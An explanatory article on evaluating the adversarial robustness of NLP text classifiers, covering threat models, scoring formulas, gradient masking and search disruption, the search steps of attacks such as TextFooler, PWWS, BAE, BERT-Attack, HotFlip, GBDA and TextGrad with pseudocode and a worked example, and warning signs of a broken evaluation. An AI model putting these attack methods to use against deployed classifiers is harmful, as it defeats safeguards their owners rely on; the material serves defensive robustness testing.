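# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of NLP models: gradient masking, disrupted search and adaptive attacks

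## What a robustness score measures and why it can be too high

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. In natural language processing (NLP), the model tested is usually a text classifier, which sorts texts into classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative. A program called the attack rewrites each text within set limits and tries to make the classifier err. The robustness score is the share of texts that the classifier still gets right.

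A successful rewrite is called an adversarial example, which is an input changed within set limits so that the model gets it wrong even though the right answer stays the same. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a collection of film reviews. The original reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The paper's attack, TextFooler, replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The classifier's label changed from negative to positive, although a human reader would see the same complaint in both versions.

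People have to judge whether the right answer stayed the same. When Jin and colleagues had human judges label a shuffled mix of originals and rewrites, the labels for the original and its rewrite agreed for 92% of the film reviews and for 85% of the items in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. So a few of the successes that the program counts are probably not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

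### What the attacker may change, see and spend

A robustness score applies only to a particular threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they may see and what resources they may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal varies by task. For example, an attack on a sentiment classifier usually succeeds if it causes any wrong classification, whereas the owner of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

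The perturbation limit sets how much an attack may change the input. For images, it is a number, such as the largest change allowed to any pixel. Text has no such natural measure of change, so attacks use a substitute. Jin and colleagues require Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε, where X is the original text, X′ is the rewritten text, ε is the threshold, and Sim is a similarity score computed with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector.

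A robustness score means very little without the attack's perturbation limit, because the limit affects the score considerably. Removing TextFooler's similarity check lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, on attacked film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%, but also made the rewritten reviews less similar to the originals. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) compared TextFooler with an older attack, GeneticAttack, under equal constraints and found that TextFooler's advantage had come from its more lenient limits, not from a better search.

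The software library *TextAttack* (2020) builds every text attack from four parts: a goal function that defines success, constraints on the rewrite, a transformation that generates possible changes, and a search method for choosing among them. The threat model roughly determines the goal function and the constraints. The tester chooses the transformation and the search method, and a poor search method will miss adversarial examples that the threat model allows.

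Attacks also differ in how much access they have to the model. With gradient access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how the output responds to small changes in the input. With score access, the attacker can only submit texts and read the probability of each class, as TextFooler does. With label access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Each level also provides the information available at the more limited levels.

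Security practice assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues say evaluations should assume the same, though the defence may keep small, replaceable secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each query. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) object to artificially low limits on the attacker's computation. They argue that a defence on which an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find is no more robust than one on which it takes one second.

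### Adversarial accuracy and attack success rate

Two figures report the outcome. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed; for classifiers, that means the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Clean accuracy, the accuracy with no attack, connects them:

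attack success rate = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran TextFooler against a sentiment classifier built on the language model DeBERTa. The classifier labelled 88.96% of reviews correctly before the attack (its clean accuracy) and 17.82% after it (its adversarial accuracy). The attack's success rate, the share of correct answers it turned into errors, was therefore about 80% ((88.96 − 17.82) / 88.96).

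The formula also reproduces published figures. Jin and colleagues' attack cut one classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 96.0% to 2.1%. Dividing that 93.9-point drop by the original 96.0% gives 97.8%, the success rate they report.

Adversarial accuracy and attack success rate can rank classifiers differently. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 42% and another's from 80% to 40%. The first model has the higher adversarial accuracy, but the attack also succeeds more often against it (56% versus 50%). Clean accuracy therefore has to be reported with either figure.

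### Why the score is only an upper bound

Take the inputs that survive an attack. For some of them no permitted change would fool the model. Call their share of the test set R, the true robustness. For the others a permitted change exists and the attack did not find it. Call their share M, for missed. Then

adversarial accuracy = R + M

and since M cannot be negative, adversarial accuracy is never below R. A stronger attack makes M smaller and the score lower while the model stays exactly as it was.

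Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this in terms of loss, the number that measures how wrong a model's output is. The true adversarial risk L is the average, over inputs, of the worst loss that any permitted change can cause. The measured risk L̂ uses whatever change one particular attack f came up with. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

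obscurity = L − L̂

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the obscurity is M. An ordinary test error can be too high or too low by chance. More test data brings it closer to the true value but does not correct the measured adversarial risk, which is systematically too low.

Trying every permitted change would close the gap, but there are too many. The film reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked average 20 words, and TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms for a word, which allows about 10³⁴ versions of one review before any filtering. The attack sent BERT an average of 166 queries per review, so the robustness score depends on which queries it chose.

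The TextFooler paper also reports what happens when the attack chooses which words to alter at random. TextFooler normally first ranks words by how much each affects the model's score. With this ranking, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. With random selection, but the same replacement step and share of altered words, accuracy under attack was 68.3%. On news topics, it was 12.5% with the ranking and 80.8% with random selection. A tester who had only the weaker attack would have reported a fairly robust classifier.

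A small search budget can also make a robustness score too high, and it can distort comparisons between models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a text-retrieval model before and after adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). The training seemed to reduce the attack's success far more when the search was limited to 128 steps than when it was wider and could run to 512 steps.

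A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) argue that a paraphrase that stays within the limit and flips the prediction shows that the model is vulnerable, with no theory needed. They argue that a report should include a failed attack only alongside the search procedure that produced it. According to Athalye and colleagues, one working attack is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Only certified robustness, a proof that no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer, bounds R from below.

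The bound holds only for the limit as the program checks it. If the similarity threshold lets through rewrites that change the meaning, the attack counts some correct predictions as errors, and the score can fall below the model's robustness to rewrites that keep the meaning. The human labels above suggest that this effect is small for TextFooler on film reviews, though not zero.

### Gradient masking in image models

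A weak attack can fail against any model. A more troublesome case is when a property of the model makes a strong attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers first found this in image classifiers, with attacks that follow gradients. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss rises as each number in the input changes, and an attack moves the input in the direction of steepest rise. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

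*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) explains the difference between robustness and gradient masking geometrically. Making a model robust moves its decision boundary, the border between one predicted class and the next, further from the input, while masking leaves the boundary near and makes the gradient point elsewhere. One network in the study, trained on adversarial examples from a one-step gradient attack, had 71.0% accuracy on clean inputs. Its accuracy rose to 88.5% under the one-step attack at the larger of two perturbation limits, but fell to zero under an attack that took many gradient steps.

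The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They showed that hiding a model's gradients does not remove its vulnerability to adversarial examples. They used a transfer attack, in which the attacker sees only the target's output labels, trains a substitute network on them, computes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the target. They tested it on defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the gradients around the training data. The direct gradient attack failed against the distilled network, but the examples from the substitute worked at every distillation setting they tried.

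The results for adversarial training were more mixed. When the model was trained with small perturbations, the transfer attack did better than the direct one, at 71% against 43%. When the training perturbations were twice as large, it did worse, at 10% against 30%. Masking therefore explained only some of the apparent robustness.

The problem became famous two years later, when Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the defence's design. They distinguished three kinds and devised techniques to get past each. The table below gives accuracies for one defence of each kind. In the last column, no pixel changes by more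 than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of obfuscated gradient | What goes wrong | Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | The gradient is missing or wrong, because a step has no derivative or is numerically unstable | Thermometer encoding, which turns pixel values into strings of bits | 50% | 0% |
| Stochastic | The gradient changes from run to run, because the defence randomises the network or its input | Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
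| Vanishing or exploding | The gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up over a very long computation | PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model first | 46% | 9% |

The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. They did not reduce the robustness claimed for the remaining two defences, which were forms of adversarial training. Thermometer encoding had also been combined with adversarial training, with a claimed accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is less than adversarial training achieved by itself. The original evaluation had not shown that adding the encoding lowered accuracy under attack.

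Uesato and colleagues reached much the same conclusion that year with a different attack, which estimates the gradient of the loss from the model's outputs alone. It reduced the robustness score of one image-denoising defence from 75% to zero.

Testing for gradient masking has long been standard advice in image research, but masking still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in a simple convolutional network and a ResNet-20 trained on voting data. The networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and the study traced the zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

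### Why attacks without gradients fail too

Black-box attacks are unaffected by gradient masking only in the narrow sense that they don't compute gradients, so gradients can't mislead them. Gomes makes the broader claim that gradient masking doesn't affect these attacks because they have no access to gradients. If that were right, it wouldn't affect most text attacks, since they work from scores.

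A score-based attack chooses its edits by comparing scores. It deletes or swaps a word, queries the model again, and measures how far the score of the correct class has dropped. This works when the differences between scores reflect the effects of the words. If the scores are so close to certainty that changing any single word makes no visible difference, the attack can't rank the words. If the model gives different scores to the same text on two occasions, the attack may be ranking words by noise. Search disruption occurs when the scores or labels returned to an attack without gradients no longer guide its search.

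Carlini and colleagues warned of this problem in 2019 and said randomised models were the most common cause at the time. Benchmark results published by Gomes include a likely case. Against a defence called Adversarial Interpolation, a many-step gradient attack left accuracy at 73.5% and a gradient-free attack left it at 73.0%. AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the comparison, reduced it to 39.0%. The gradient-free attack ran for only 15 iterations, which may explain part of the gap between its result and AutoAttack's. Even so, anyone who took the agreement between the first two figures as confirmation would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 34 percentage points.

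Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels are harder to disrupt by accident, because they don't use its confidence scores. However, they need many more queries, and a model that randomises its answers can disrupt them too.

Raina and colleagues showed that extreme confidence in text classifiers hampers score-based attacks much as masked gradients hamper gradient attacks. They call the result an illusion of robustness, a measured gain that disappears once the attack's search is repaired. The illusion can arise unintentionally, as it did in their experiments with a training method meant to make models more robust.

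## How a text attack searches for an adversarial example

Most attacks on text classifiers change a text one word at a time and use the model's scores to decide which changes to keep. *TextAttack* treats this as a combinatorial search, a search through combinations of small changes for one that makes the model err. No attack can try every combination, so each uses shortcuts that work only if the model's output for one query helps the attack choose the next.

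### The steps of a word-substitution attack

The attack first submits the original text and records the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It then measures how much each word matters. The usual test deletes one word, submits the shortened text and notes how far the probability falls:

I(wᵢ) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without wᵢ)

Here X is the text, y is its correct class, F_y is the probability the model gives to that class, and I(wᵢ) is the importance of the i-th word. A large value means the prediction depended on the word, and a negative value means the word counted against the correct class. Sorting the words by I(wᵢ) gives the importance ranking.

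In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new class's probability to the importance score of any word whose deletion alone changes the label. With two classes, this only doubles the scores of words that already rank first, so it affects the order only when there are three or more classes.

The attack then works down the ranking. For each word, it generates candidate replacements, discards those that break the constraints, and submits the text to the model with each remaining candidate substituted in turn. If a candidate changes the predicted label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves on to the next word. This search is greedy because it makes the best immediate replacement at each step and never revisits earlier ones.

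```
p ← F_y(X)                                   (1 query)
for each word w_i in X:
    I_i ← p − F_y(X without w_i)             (1 query per word)

X' ← X
for each word w_i, from highest I_i to lowest:
    C ← candidate replacements for w_i
    remove from C every candidate that breaks a constraint
    for each c in C:
        query the model on X' with c in place of w_i   (1 query)
    if any candidate changed the label:
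        return the label-changing version most similar to X
    if the best candidate lowers F_y:
        put that candidate into X'
return failure
```

The constraint checks run on the attacker's own tools, so they don't query the target model. Besides its sentence-similarity check, TextFooler requires a candidate to be the same part of speech as the original word. Jin and colleagues write that the similarity check compares the new sentence with the original, but in their pseudocode it compares the new sentence with the current, partly altered version. Under the second rule, several small changes could add up to a sentence less similar to the original than the threshold seems to allow. A tester should find out which comparison the software makes.

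### A six-word example

Take an invented review, "Wooden actors slowly recite tired jokes", and an invented classifier that calls it negative with probability 0.94. Deleting each word in turn gives these results:

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| wooden | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| slowly | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| recite | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| actors | 0.93 | 0.01 |
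| jokes | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The attack starts with "tired". Suppose four candidates pass the constraints: "worn" gives 0.64, "weary" 0.77, "hackneyed" 0.88 and "stale" 0.96. None changes the label, so the attack keeps "worn" and tries replacements for "wooden": "stilted" gives 0.70, "stiff" 0.57, "lifeless" 0.91 and "rigid" 0.46. With two classes, 0.46 for "negative" means the label is now "positive". The attack stops and returns "Rigid actors slowly recite worn jokes", which a reader would still take as a complaint.

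The search took 15 queries: one for the original, six for the ranking and four for each of two words. If it had gone through all six words, it would have needed 1 + 6 + (6 × 4) = 31. An exhaustive search would have to cover 5⁶ = 15,625 sentences, because each of the six positions can hold the original word or one of four substitutes. For n words with m substitutes each, the greedy search needs at most 1 + n + nm queries, and the exhaustive search needs (m + 1)ⁿ.

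The greedy search can miss an adversarial example because, even when it runs to the end, it tests only 25 of the 15,625 permitted sentences, counting the original. If the only sentence that fooled the classifier combined "lifeless" with "stale", the search would never test it, because "stale" looked like the worst choice when the attack tried it alone.

Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler's query count rose almost in proportion to the length of the text, at roughly two to eight queries per word. Against BERT, it averaged 1,134 queries on IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words.

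*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) names beam search and population-based search as the main alternatives to greedy search. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of one. Population-based methods, such as genetic algorithms, keep a pool of altered texts and create new ones from the best. They need more queries to the model. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lists 6,493 queries per IMDB review for a genetic attack, though that figure comes from only 50 reviews.

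### How five attacks fill in the steps

Five attacks recur in robustness evaluations of text classifiers: TextFooler, BERT-Attack (Li and colleagues), PWWS, BAE and DeepWordBug. PWWS comes from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), BAE from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), and DeepWordBug from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018). The table describes each attack as its paper defines it. A logit is the raw score for a class, before the model turns its scores into probabilities.

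| Attack | Importance ranking | Candidates and filters | Which candidate it keeps | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Fall in probability when the word is deleted | Up to 50 near-synonyms from word vectors; part of speech; sentence similarity | The one that lowers the correct class's probability most | First label change |
| PWWS | Effect of the word's best synonym, weighted by the fall in probability when an "unknown word" token replaces the word | Synonyms from the WordNet dictionary; names of the same type | The one with the largest effect on the original text | First label change |
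| BAE | Fall in probability when the word is deleted | BERT's guesses for a hidden word; sentence similarity; part of speech for replacements | The one that lowers the correct class's probability most | First label change |
| BERT-Attack | Fall in the correct class's logit when a mask token replaces the word | BERT's predictions with the word left visible; no stop words (such as "the"); no antonyms in sentiment tasks | The one that lowers the correct class's score most | First label change |
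| DeepWordBug | Fall in score when an "unknown word" token replaces the word, or the effect of adding the word to the text before or after it | Random typos, up to a total edit distance | No comparison | When the edits run out |

PWWS spends most of its queries before it changes anything. It tries every synonym of every word in the original text and picks the best synonym for each. Then it orders the words by

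H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where ΔPᵢ is the fall in probability from the best synonym, S lists the falls when each word becomes unknown, and softmax turns that list into positive weights that sum to 1. On the six-word review, this takes 31 queries before the first replacement. The weights turn out to matter little. If unknown tokens had the same effects as deletions in the example, "tired" would get only about 1.4 times the weight of "jokes", so the order would mostly follow the measured effects of the synonyms.

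Ren and colleagues' experiments help to show how much an attack gains from ranking the words and how much from choosing the synonyms. They attacked a convolutional network that classified 86.6% of IMDB reviews correctly. Substituting random synonyms reduced its accuracy to 45.4%. Choosing the best synonym for each word, but going through the words in reading order, reduced it to 10.0%. Ordering the words by the unknown-token test reduced it only slightly further, to 9.6%, and ordering them by the full PWWS score reduced it to 5.5%.

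That seems to conflict with TextFooler's results, where choosing words at random made the attack far weaker. The difference is probably that Jin and colleagues held the share of altered words fixed, whereas Ren and colleagues let each search continue until the label changed. PWWS altered 3.8% of the words and the reading-order search 15.1%. A good ranking therefore matters most when the threat model allows few changes. DeepWordBug's results fit this pattern, since with 30 character edits per text, random selection left a news classifier's accuracy at 89.3%, while the attack's best ranking lowered it to 21.3%.

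BAE and BERT-Attack both use BERT to generate candidate replacements for a word. BAE masks the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. This produces fluent sentences, but for "the food was good" BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good", so BAE relies on its similarity filter to remove such cases. BERT-Attack leaves the word visible, which keeps the candidates closer to the original meaning and generates them for every position in a single pass. Against a BERT classifier on IMDB, BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler, and reduced accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6%.

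BAE can also insert words. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, its replacement-only version was weaker than TextFooler, leaving accuracy at 31% compared with 27%. When BAE could replace or insert a word at each position, accuracy fell to 16%. A tester who reports a result "under BAE" should therefore name the version.

DeepWordBug did not need to compare candidate typos when attacking the word-level models it first targeted, because those models had a fixed vocabulary and turned nearly every typo into the same "unknown" token. The unknown-token ranking measured the effect of that substitution exactly. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so different typos can have different effects, and the ranking only approximates them.

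DeepWordBug needs access only to the model's output scores, because all its scoring functions compare the model's outputs on different versions of a text. Gao and colleagues call it a black-box attack, which they define as having no access to the model's structure, parameters or gradients. Raina and colleagues list it as white-box. The confusion may come from the original paper, which twice calls the scoring functions "white-box" in its section on experiments. DeepWordBug is one of the four attacks Raina and colleagues ran, but its inclusion does not mean that their results cover a gradient attack.

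Software implementations of attacks can also differ from the papers. The greedy search in TextAttack's code has a setting for how to rank words, and by default it ranks them by replacing each one with an unknown token instead of deleting it. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists PWWS under the same general search, with its own ranking option. An attack's name therefore doesn't fully describe what a tester ran.

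### Attacks that see only labels

Researchers call access to scores "soft-label" and access to the label alone "hard-label". Without scores, the importance formula is almost useless. In the six-word example, the model would label all six shortened reviews "negative", so the attacker would learn nothing about which word to change first.

The simplest label-only attack makes random permitted edits until the predicted label changes. Ren and colleagues' random baseline did this and cut the IMDB classifier's accuracy by 41 percentage points, but it replaced 22% of the words. Once the label is wrong, the attacker can undo unnecessary edits by restoring the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong.

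A transfer attack also needs only labels from the target. Its success depends on how similar the models are and how many examples the attacker can try. Jin and colleagues gave BERT IMDB reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, and it classified 90.2% of them correctly. When Gao and colleagues transferred misspelt texts between similar recurrent networks, accuracy fell from about 90% to between 20% and 50%.

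In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) produce a probability distribution over altered texts rather than a fixed set of examples. The attacker can draw new texts from this distribution and submit them to the target model until it makes an error. The paper reports that this method matched or exceeded existing black-box attacks, most of which need the target model's scores.

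### Attacks that follow gradients

An attacker with the model's weights can estimate the effects of many changes at once, but this is difficult for text because text is discrete. An image attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, whereas a text attack cannot change the word "tired" by a similarly small amount.

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, uses the gradient to choose among discrete changes. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one place to the other. The estimated change in the model's loss J is then

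∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for the two characters. One run of the model and one gradient computation supply these numbers for every position and every character. The attack makes the most promising changes and uses beam search to combine them. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

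The estimate is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while a flip replaces one character with another. Even so, HotFlip made its character-level classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. A word-level version with strict constraints and at most two replacements succeeded on only 2% of correctly classified film reviews. That low rate is more likely due to the strict limits than to any robustness in the model, since TextFooler, under looser limits, later cut a similar network's accuracy on film reviews from 78.0% to 2.8%.

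Guo and colleagues' attack, GBDA, makes the choice of word itself continuous. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in five steps:

1. For each position in the text, the attack sets up one adjustable number for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities.
2. It gives the model a weighted mixture of token vectors instead of a single token. A position that is 60% "worn" and 40% "weary" gets a vector between the two.
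3. It adds random noise to the numbers before the softmax (the "Gumbel-softmax"), so that each mixture resembles a random draw of one token while gradients can still pass through it.
4. It adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. The quantity it minimises combines the margin, which is the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of the strongest rival, with penalties for clumsy language and for drifting from the original meaning.
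5. It draws real tokens from the final probabilities and submits the resulting texts until the model errs or the attack reaches its limit on draws.

The last step is necessary because the model may misclassify a mixture but classify every nearby real sentence correctly. GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%, while BERT-Attack cut it to 10.6%. However, GBDA only penalises changes in meaning and sets no firm limit on them, so the two attacks did not work under equal constraints. Tuning GBDA can also take a lot of computation. *SPARTA* (2025) used it as a baseline attack on models that mark the part of an image a text describes, and the search for good settings took about 31 hours on 24 high-end graphics processors.

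The TextGrad attack (Hou, Jia and colleagues, *TEXTGRAD*, 2022) decides separately which positions to change and which candidate to put in each. Both decisions consist of yes-or-no choices, which the attack relaxes to numbers between 0 and 1 and treats as probabilities. At every step, it samples 20 sets of choices, runs the resulting texts through the model, and averages the gradients of the margin. It then moves the probabilities in the direction that shrinks the margin and adjusts them to respect the limit on the number of changes. Unlike GBDA, it measures the loss on real tokens throughout the search.

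Hou and colleagues also ran a greedy attack with the same candidate words as TextGrad, which makes the comparison mainly one of search methods. These are the attack success rates against BERT, with changes to at most a quarter of each text:

| Dataset | Greedy search, same candidates | GBDA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 87.8% | 85.7% | 93.5% |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 88.2% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
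| RTE (inference between sentences) | 60.7% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 68.0% | 63.5% | 70.5% |
| AG News (news topics) | 60.4% | 70.3% | 74.5% |

TextGrad beat the greedy search on every dataset, by 2.5 to 14 points, so the greedy search had missed adversarial examples even on an undefended model. Some of the gap may come from TextGrad's restarts from random positions, which Hou and colleagues found helpful, rather than from its use of gradients. BBA, which uses only queries, was stronger than TextGrad on AG News, reaching 74.7%. On SST-2, TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per text, compared with 1.0 for TextFooler and 11.4 for GBDA.

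The gap was much wider on a BERT model trained on adversarial examples from TextFooler. TextFooler succeeded on 43.6% of texts and TextGrad on 81.8%. BAE, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded on 77.5%, so most of the model's apparent robustness was specific to TextFooler.

### Where the search can be misled

The importance ranking depends on small differences between scores. In the six-word example, the importance values of "slowly", "recite" and "actors" lie within 0.03 of one another. If the classifier's interface rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, all three words would appear to have no effect. Noise can also change the ranking. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a defence, adding random numbers inside the model so that the attack changes the wrong words.

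The choice of replacement can fail even when the words have been ranked correctly. TextFooler and BERT-Attack accept a replacement only if it lowers the score of the correct class. If every candidate leaves the score unchanged, they keep the original word, and if this happens at every word, the text does not change. The program then records a failed attack, although it has never tried substitutes in combination. PWWS has a related weakness with any model, because it measures each synonym in the original text and does not measure again after the first replacement. A gradient attack fails in an equivalent way when the gradient ranks the wrong token highest.

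The stopping test uses only the label. Scores very close to 0 or 1 do not affect it as long as the classes stay in the correct order, so an attack with useless scores can still succeed by luck. Randomised answers do affect it, because a single random draw can make a harmless rewrite look like a success, or hide a real adversarial example so that the search continues. DeepWordBug, as published, tests the label only after making all its edits. If the third typo changes the label and the tenth changes it back, the attack counts as a failure even though it produced an adversarial example earlier.

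## Signs that the attack failed and the model did not hold

Comparing attacks can often show whether a high score comes from a robust model or a broken search. If attack B is allowed to do everything attack A can do, and more, under the same constraints, B should succeed on every text where A succeeds. If B fails on one of those texts, it has missed an adversarial example.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs based on comparisons of this kind. Carlini and colleagues repeat them in a longer checklist and add a comparison with transfer attacks. The table adapts all six from image models to text models.

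| Warning sign | What a tester would see with a text classifier | Why it points to a broken search |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker attack beats a stronger one | Greedy search breaks more texts than beam search with the same candidates and constraints | The stronger search compares more combinations, so it should rarely do worse |
| An attack with less access beats one with more | A label-only attack beats TextFooler, or TextFooler beats a gradient attack | An attacker can always ignore extra information, so losing because of it means that it is misleading |
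| Transfer beats direct attack | Rewrites that fooled an ordinary classifier work better on the defended one than rewrites made against it | Adversarial examples exist, and a search with access to the target did not find them |
| Random substitution succeeds where guided search fails | Random picks from the attack's own synonym lists change labels that survived the attack | The guidance is worse than none |
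| A larger budget does not help | Accuracy stays level when the attack may replace 40% of the words instead of 10% | The larger limit permits every rewrite that the smaller one permits, and many more |
| Unlimited changes do not bring accuracy to zero | Some texts survive even when any word may go in any position | The attacker could paste in a text from another class, so a label-changing input always exists |

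### Which differences count

These comparisons would be exact for perfect attackers, but real attacks use approximations. Beam search, for example, can discard a partial rewrite that would have led greedy search to success. Gradient attacks on text rely on estimates, and in Hou and colleagues' experiments a query-only attack narrowly beat their gradient attack on news topics, even though the model was undefended. A tester should therefore run the same pair of attacks on an ordinary model trained on the same data, and look for a reversal that is much larger on the defended model.

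Two attacks that each leave the model with 60% accuracy may have succeeded on different texts, which average accuracy doesn't show. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing results input by input. They expect very few inputs on which a gradient attack fails but a gradient-free attack succeeds, and they advise checking whether those inputs have something in common.

Random search is informative mainly when it succeeds. If a share q of the permitted rewrites is adversarial, k random draws find at least one with probability

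1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries per input. The six-word review from the previous section had 15,625 permitted versions. If only one of them were adversarial, 10,000 random tries would find it just 47% of the time. For a 20-word review with 10³⁴ versions, random search has almost no chance of success unless adversarial versions are common.

A more sensitive test for text is to switch off the importance ranking and change words in random order. On an ordinary BERT classifier, TextFooler is far weaker without its ranking. If switching it off makes almost no difference on a defended model, with the same limit on altered words, the ranking probably no longer identifies the words that matter to the model.

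The budget test works best as a curve of accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Gomes measured two points on this curve for a range of image defences. Doubling the pixel limit lowered one apparently sound model's accuracy under a many-step gradient attack from 59.0% to 33.0%. For Adversarial Interpolation, which AutoAttack had shown to be much weaker than it looked, accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 70.0%.

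With TextFooler, raising the cap on altered words cannot reduce the success rate, because the attack follows the same path and stops at the first label change. The warning sign is therefore a success rate that stays flat as the cap rises. DeepWordBug makes all its edits before it tests the label, so a larger budget can lower its success rate even on a model with ordinary scores. Loosening a synonym filter can also lead a greedy search to a worse sequence of edits.

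A test that allows unlimited changes is easy to set up incorrectly for text. Even without its filters, TextFooler chooses from only 50 near-synonyms per word, so an unchanged prediction is little evidence that the search failed. The test also needs a wider candidate list, for instance one that includes words from texts of the other class. If the attack still fails, the model's scores are probably not guiding it towards a text that changes the prediction, even though such a text certainly exists.

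Even then, the result depends on the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran unlimited attacks on six published image defences and saw failures on all six, which they took as evidence that the robustness figures were unreliable. On one of the six, which had been trained with extra unlabelled images, the attacks failed on three or four of ten test images. Gomes ran a different unlimited gradient attack on the same defence and brought its accuracy to zero. So this sign shows that a particular attack needs repair, and is much weaker evidence about the model.

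### A transfer test on an adversarially trained classifier

Raina and colleagues give a full example of the transfer test in text. They trained two DeBERTa classifiers on film reviews, one with ordinary training and one with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word vectors and combines the gradients from several attacked versions of each text. Clean accuracy was 88.96% for the ordinary model and 87.90% for the DDi-AT model. DDi-AT training also made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer.

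The table shows each model's accuracy under direct attack, and the DDi-AT model's accuracy on rewrites made to attack the ordinary model.

| Attack | Ordinary model, direct | DDi-AT, direct | DDi-AT, transferred rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 39.18% | 48.91% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 56.54% | 52.47% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 61.07% | 50.00% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 66.73% | 48.53% |

The transferred rewrites undermine DDi-AT's direct results, which make it look about three times as robust as the ordinary model against three of the four attacks. DeepWordBug's rewrites did 18 points more damage to DDi-AT when made for a different model than when made for DDi-AT itself, and PWWS's did 11 points more. TextFooler's gap is only 4 points, with reported spreads of 1.7 and 1.2 points on the two figures, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

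With BAE, by contrast, the direct attack beat the transferred one by almost 10 points, so a tester who ran only BAE would have seen no sign of a problem.

Transfer itself probably weakens an attack, because the rewrites suit the model they were made for. The warning sign therefore appears only if the direct attack has been weakened more than the transferred one. Compared with their results on the ordinary model, BAE lost about 8 points when attacking DDi-AT directly and about 18 in transfer, while DeepWordBug lost 47 points directly and 28 in transfer. The sign catches severe disruption but can miss mild cases.

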